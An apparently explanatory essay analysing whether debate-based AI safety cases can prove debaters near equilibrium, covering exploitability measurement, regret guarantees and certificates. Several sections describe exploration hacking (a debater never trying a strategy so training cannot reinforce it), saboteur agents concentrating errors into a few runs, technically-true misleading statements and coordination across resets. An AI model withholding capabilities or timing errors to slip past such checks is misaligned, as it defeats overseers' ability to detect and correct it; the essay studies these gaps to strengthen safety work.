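To compute exploitability exactly, a program must find the opponent's best response in every situation that could arise, which is feasible only if it can work through the whole game. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2026) presents programs that do this for five fairly large games. One is a version of liar's dice, and the others are versions of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 and 27 million situations that a player can tell apart, and the computation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds.

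Rudolph and colleagues used these programs to compare seven learning algorithms over 7,000 training runs. General-purpose policy gradient methods, which developers also use to train language models, did at least as well as algorithms designed for this kind of game. This is mildly encouraging for debate, but four of the five games are quite similar, and the ranking might change with longer training. In one version of Hex, an algorithm called PSRO, under some settings, found an exact equilibrium with some random seeds but not others. A developer who can't compute exploitability might not be able to tell such runs apart.

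They also say that success in large games requires a policy that is strong but "not necessarily numerically close to Nash". Their measurements therefore don't show how far the trained policies are from equilibrium strategies.

Debates in ordinary language are far too large for this approach. *AI safety by debate via regret minimization* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) loosely estimates that a vocabulary of 200,000 words allows about 10⁵³⁰ different statements of up to 100 words. Many of these are redundant or meaningless, but no program could check even a tiny fraction of the rest.

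### Opponents that find some of the exploits

In larger games, researchers freeze a strategy and look for an opponent that beats it. If the opponent wins more than the value of the game, the excess is a lower bound on the strategy's exploitability. A better opponent might win more, so the search can't provide an upper bound.

In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Bard and colleagues trained opponents against strong Go programs of the AlphaZero type. At first, the opponents won about 20 percent of games against one program and 40 percent against another. The researchers then started the opponents against a weakened program that looked ahead very little, and worked up to the full-strength version. After this training, the opponents won around 90 percent of games.

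Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players alternate colours, so that the value is 0. An opponent who wins 20 percent of games has an average payoff of −0.6, which reveals no exploitability. An opponent who wins 90 percent has an average payoff of 0.8, so the program's exploitability is at least 0.8 out of a possible 1. This lower bound rose because the search for weaknesses improved, while the Go programs stayed the same.

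Poker researchers have a method that takes less computation and needs no training. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, by Lisý and Bowling, describes local best response, which looks one action ahead and assumes that nobody will bet again after that. It won more than 3.18 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand against each of the four competition programs they tested. The programs would have lost only 0.75 per hand by always folding. In matches among the top three programs of the 2016 competition, the margins were below 0.024 per hand, so good results against strong opponents had not revealed this weakness.

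Local best response can also miss a weakness completely. It lost 0.54 big blinds per hand to another program, although a full best response using the same bet sizes could beat that program by 0.09. When Lisý and Bowling allowed more bet sizes, local best response won 2.4 big blinds per hand against the same program.

Finding an exploit is evidence against the claim of approximate equilibrium, but failing to find one supports the claim only to the extent that developers searched well. For prover-estimator debate, even a good search may not be enough, because an exploit worth a few millionths could break the guarantee.

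### Strategies that debaters avoid

Buhl and colleagues expect the main obstacle to be exploration hacking, although they call this "mostly a hunch". A debater could prevent training from reinforcing a strategy, such as a counterargument it is withholding from humans, by never trying it. Training would then level off as if it had reached equilibrium.

The safety case therefore requires exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the debaters aren't passing up much reward, and acknowledges that nobody knows how to obtain them. An upper bound on the duality gap would be such a guarantee, since it limits what each debater could gain by switching to any other strategy, including those it has never tried. A trained opponent doesn't provide this bound, and if it is a copy of the debater's own model, it may avoid the same strategies.

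One of their proposals is to freeze Alice and continue training Bob. If her reward doesn't fall much, they would count this as evidence against exploration hacking. But this test covers only part of the duality gap. In matching pennies, suppose the row player shows heads 60 percent of the time and the column player always shows tails. The row player's average payoff is −0.2, and further training of the column player can't lower it. The row player still has an exploitability of 0.2 and could win every round by switching to tails. Developers would also have to freeze Bob and train a new Alice against him to see whether she can earn more.

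A commenter on the sketch's online version, which UK AISI (the UK AI Security Institute) posted, doubts that developers could recognise near-optimal play, because more training will probably always improve the debaters a little. The commenter also argues that fully solving exploration hacking is almost as hard as aligning the AI. For example, if a model knows a password that a judge could verify, ordinary training might never lead it to reveal the password. A newly trained opponent would be just as unlikely to guess it, so the test would not detect the missing reward.

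### What certificates can prove

It is sometimes possible to prove an upper bound without exploring the whole game. In *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games*, Zhang and Sandholm explore part of a game and put upper and lower limits on the payoffs in the rest. They then compute how much each player could gain by switching strategies if the payoffs in the unexplored parts were as favourable as those limits allow. If neither player could gain more than ε, the strategies form an ε-equilibrium of the full game, whatever the players do in the unexplored parts. The explored part and the strategies together are called a certificate.

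In a version of the card game Goofspiel with about two million positions, a certificate for an exact equilibrium needed only 8.5 percent of the positions. When one player could see the other's bids, it needed 0.2 percent. But some games have no small certificates. If two players repeat matching pennies and only one learns the results along the way, the smallest certificate for a near-equilibrium grows almost as fast as the game.

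The bounds on unexplored payoffs also have to be correct. In debate, developers know that Alice's share of the votes lies between 0 and 1, but these bounds don't help with Bob's unexplored replies, since any of them might win him every vote. Developers would need tighter bounds that cover whole classes of replies. If the rules make Bob lose whenever he exceeds a word limit, a certificate can cover all overlong critiques at once. Nobody has a comparable rule for critiques within the limit.

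### What regret guarantees can prove

A player's regret is the difference between what it earned over many rounds and what the best single strategy would have earned against the same opponents. Suppose two players have played T rounds of a zero-sum game. Let P be the row player's average payoff, and let x̄ and ȳ be the players' average strategies. Their average regrets are

row player: max (Aȳ)ᵢ − P

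column player: P − min (x̄'A)ⱼ.

When we add these, P cancels and the sum is the duality gap of x̄ and ȳ. So proving that both players' regrets are small also proves that their average strategies have a small duality gap.

The guarantee covers the average strategies, not the final ones. To use it, a developer would have to save every version of the model and pick one at random for each debate, but developers normally deploy the last version.

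For some learning algorithms, average regret shrinks roughly as √(ln N / T), where N is the number of available strategies and T is the number of rounds. With 10⁵³⁰ statements, ln N is only about 1,220. Ignoring constant factors, reaching a gap of 0.01 would take about 12 million rounds, and reaching a gap of two millionths would take about 300 trillion.

Counting rounds underestimates how hard such an algorithm is to run, because it has to choose among all those statements in every round. Chen, Chen and colleagues show that this is feasible if an AI system can find the best statement against the opponent's past play, even after random noise changes the payoffs. But anyone with such a system could use it without the noise to compute a best response, and so measure exploitability directly. The regret guarantee therefore assumes that most of the difficulty has already been solved. Zhang and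 Sandholm also note that for methods that learn from sampled play, regret guarantees give no meaningful bound until the algorithm has visited at least as many situations as the game contains.

### One error in a thousand

Buhl and colleagues define equilibrium by each debater's expected payoff over all debates, so even a proven bound on exploitability would only limit an average. A debater could still meet the bound while losing heavily on a few questions if it did well on the others.

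Suppose honest play guarantees Alice a payoff of 1 on every question, and a wrong answer earns her 0 against the best critic. If she errs on 1 question in 1,000, her average worst-case payoff is 0.999, so her exploitability is 0.001. That figure is the same whether her errors are spread at random over trivial questions or fall on the questions that matter most, such as whether a tool for detecting sabotage works.

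More generally, suppose a class of critical questions makes up a share s of all questions. In this game, an exploitability of ε limits Alice's error rate on that class to ε/s. For ε = 0.001 and s = 0.001, this limit is 100 percent. To limit her error rate there to 1 percent with the same s, developers would need an exploitability of at most 0.00001.

If they can identify the critical questions in advance, they can measure exploitability on those questions alone. If Alice gets all of them wrong, her exploitability on them is 1. They could also give these questions higher stakes or ask them more often in training. But if they don't know which questions are critical, a random test may not include any. If one question in 1,000 is critical, a random test of 1,000 questions has a 37 percent chance of including none.

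### Low-stakes use

Buhl and colleagues deal with this difficulty by restricting the safety case to low-stakes settings, where a small number of bad decisions can do only a small amount of damage. Let D be the most harm that one decision can do, k the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, and e the error rate that remains after debate training. Over T decisions, they suggest, the total loss compared with an aligned system would be at most on the order of

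D·k·√T + D·e·T.

Per decision, the first term shrinks as T grows, but the second stays at D·e. The bound is therefore reassuring only if D is small. A low error rate would not be enough if a single decision could be catastrophic.

Since nobody knows where the judges fail, the developers treat every remaining error as if a competent saboteur had chosen it. They then argue that effective sabotage would take at least Z bad actions, and that the agent can't take that many between resets. Before using a paper, they would also have the system debate it several times, and would reject the paper if it failed any of the debates.

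Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.001, and sabotage requires 10 bad actions. The expected number of errors per run is 2. If errors were independent, 10 or more would occur in fewer than one run in 20,000. But a saboteur could take 10 bad actions in one run out of five and none in the others, and its average error rate would still be 0.001. Buhl and colleagues propose to support this step by calculating the expected number of bad actions, but that calculation doesn't rule out such a pattern. The developers would need a limit on the errors in each run, or evidence that the agent doesn't concentrate its errors in a few runs.

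Sabotage may also be possible without any errors in the paper's sense of the word. The paper acknowledges that an agent could include subtly misleading statements that are technically true, and that separate runs might coordinate despite the resets.

### High-stakes use

In a high-stakes setting, one bad action may be enough to cause serious damage. With the same 2,000 actions and independent errors, at least one error would occur in 86 percent of runs. Retraining can't prevent the damage, because it corrects the agent only afterward. Buhl and colleagues accept that their safety case fails here, and they expect the most dangerous superhuman systems not to be low-stakes.

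They reply that some very consequential work might still be low-stakes under careful conditions. For example, early systems could do the research needed to make later ones safe. They also suggest applying debate to candidate actions before the agent carries any of them out, and generating many candidates to lower the risk further. More candidates would help if they failed independently, but not if the agent is wrong about a critical question every time, because every candidate would then contain the same mistake.

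Their other hope is that evidence of a low error rate would also be evidence of something stronger. Given a theorem that limits errors, they think it reasonable to put significant weight on the agent being broadly aligned. They also find it plausible that people make fewer mistakes when judging more severe errors, so the errors people miss are mostly inconsequential. They say they are far from confident in these ideas.

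An exploitability bound can't support either hope, because the bound would be the same if the errors were concentrated on the most dangerous questions. The second hope also conflicts with the low-stakes argument, which treats each error as the worst one available. To rely on the second hope, developers would need evidence about which errors the judges miss, collected on questions where someone already knows the right answer.
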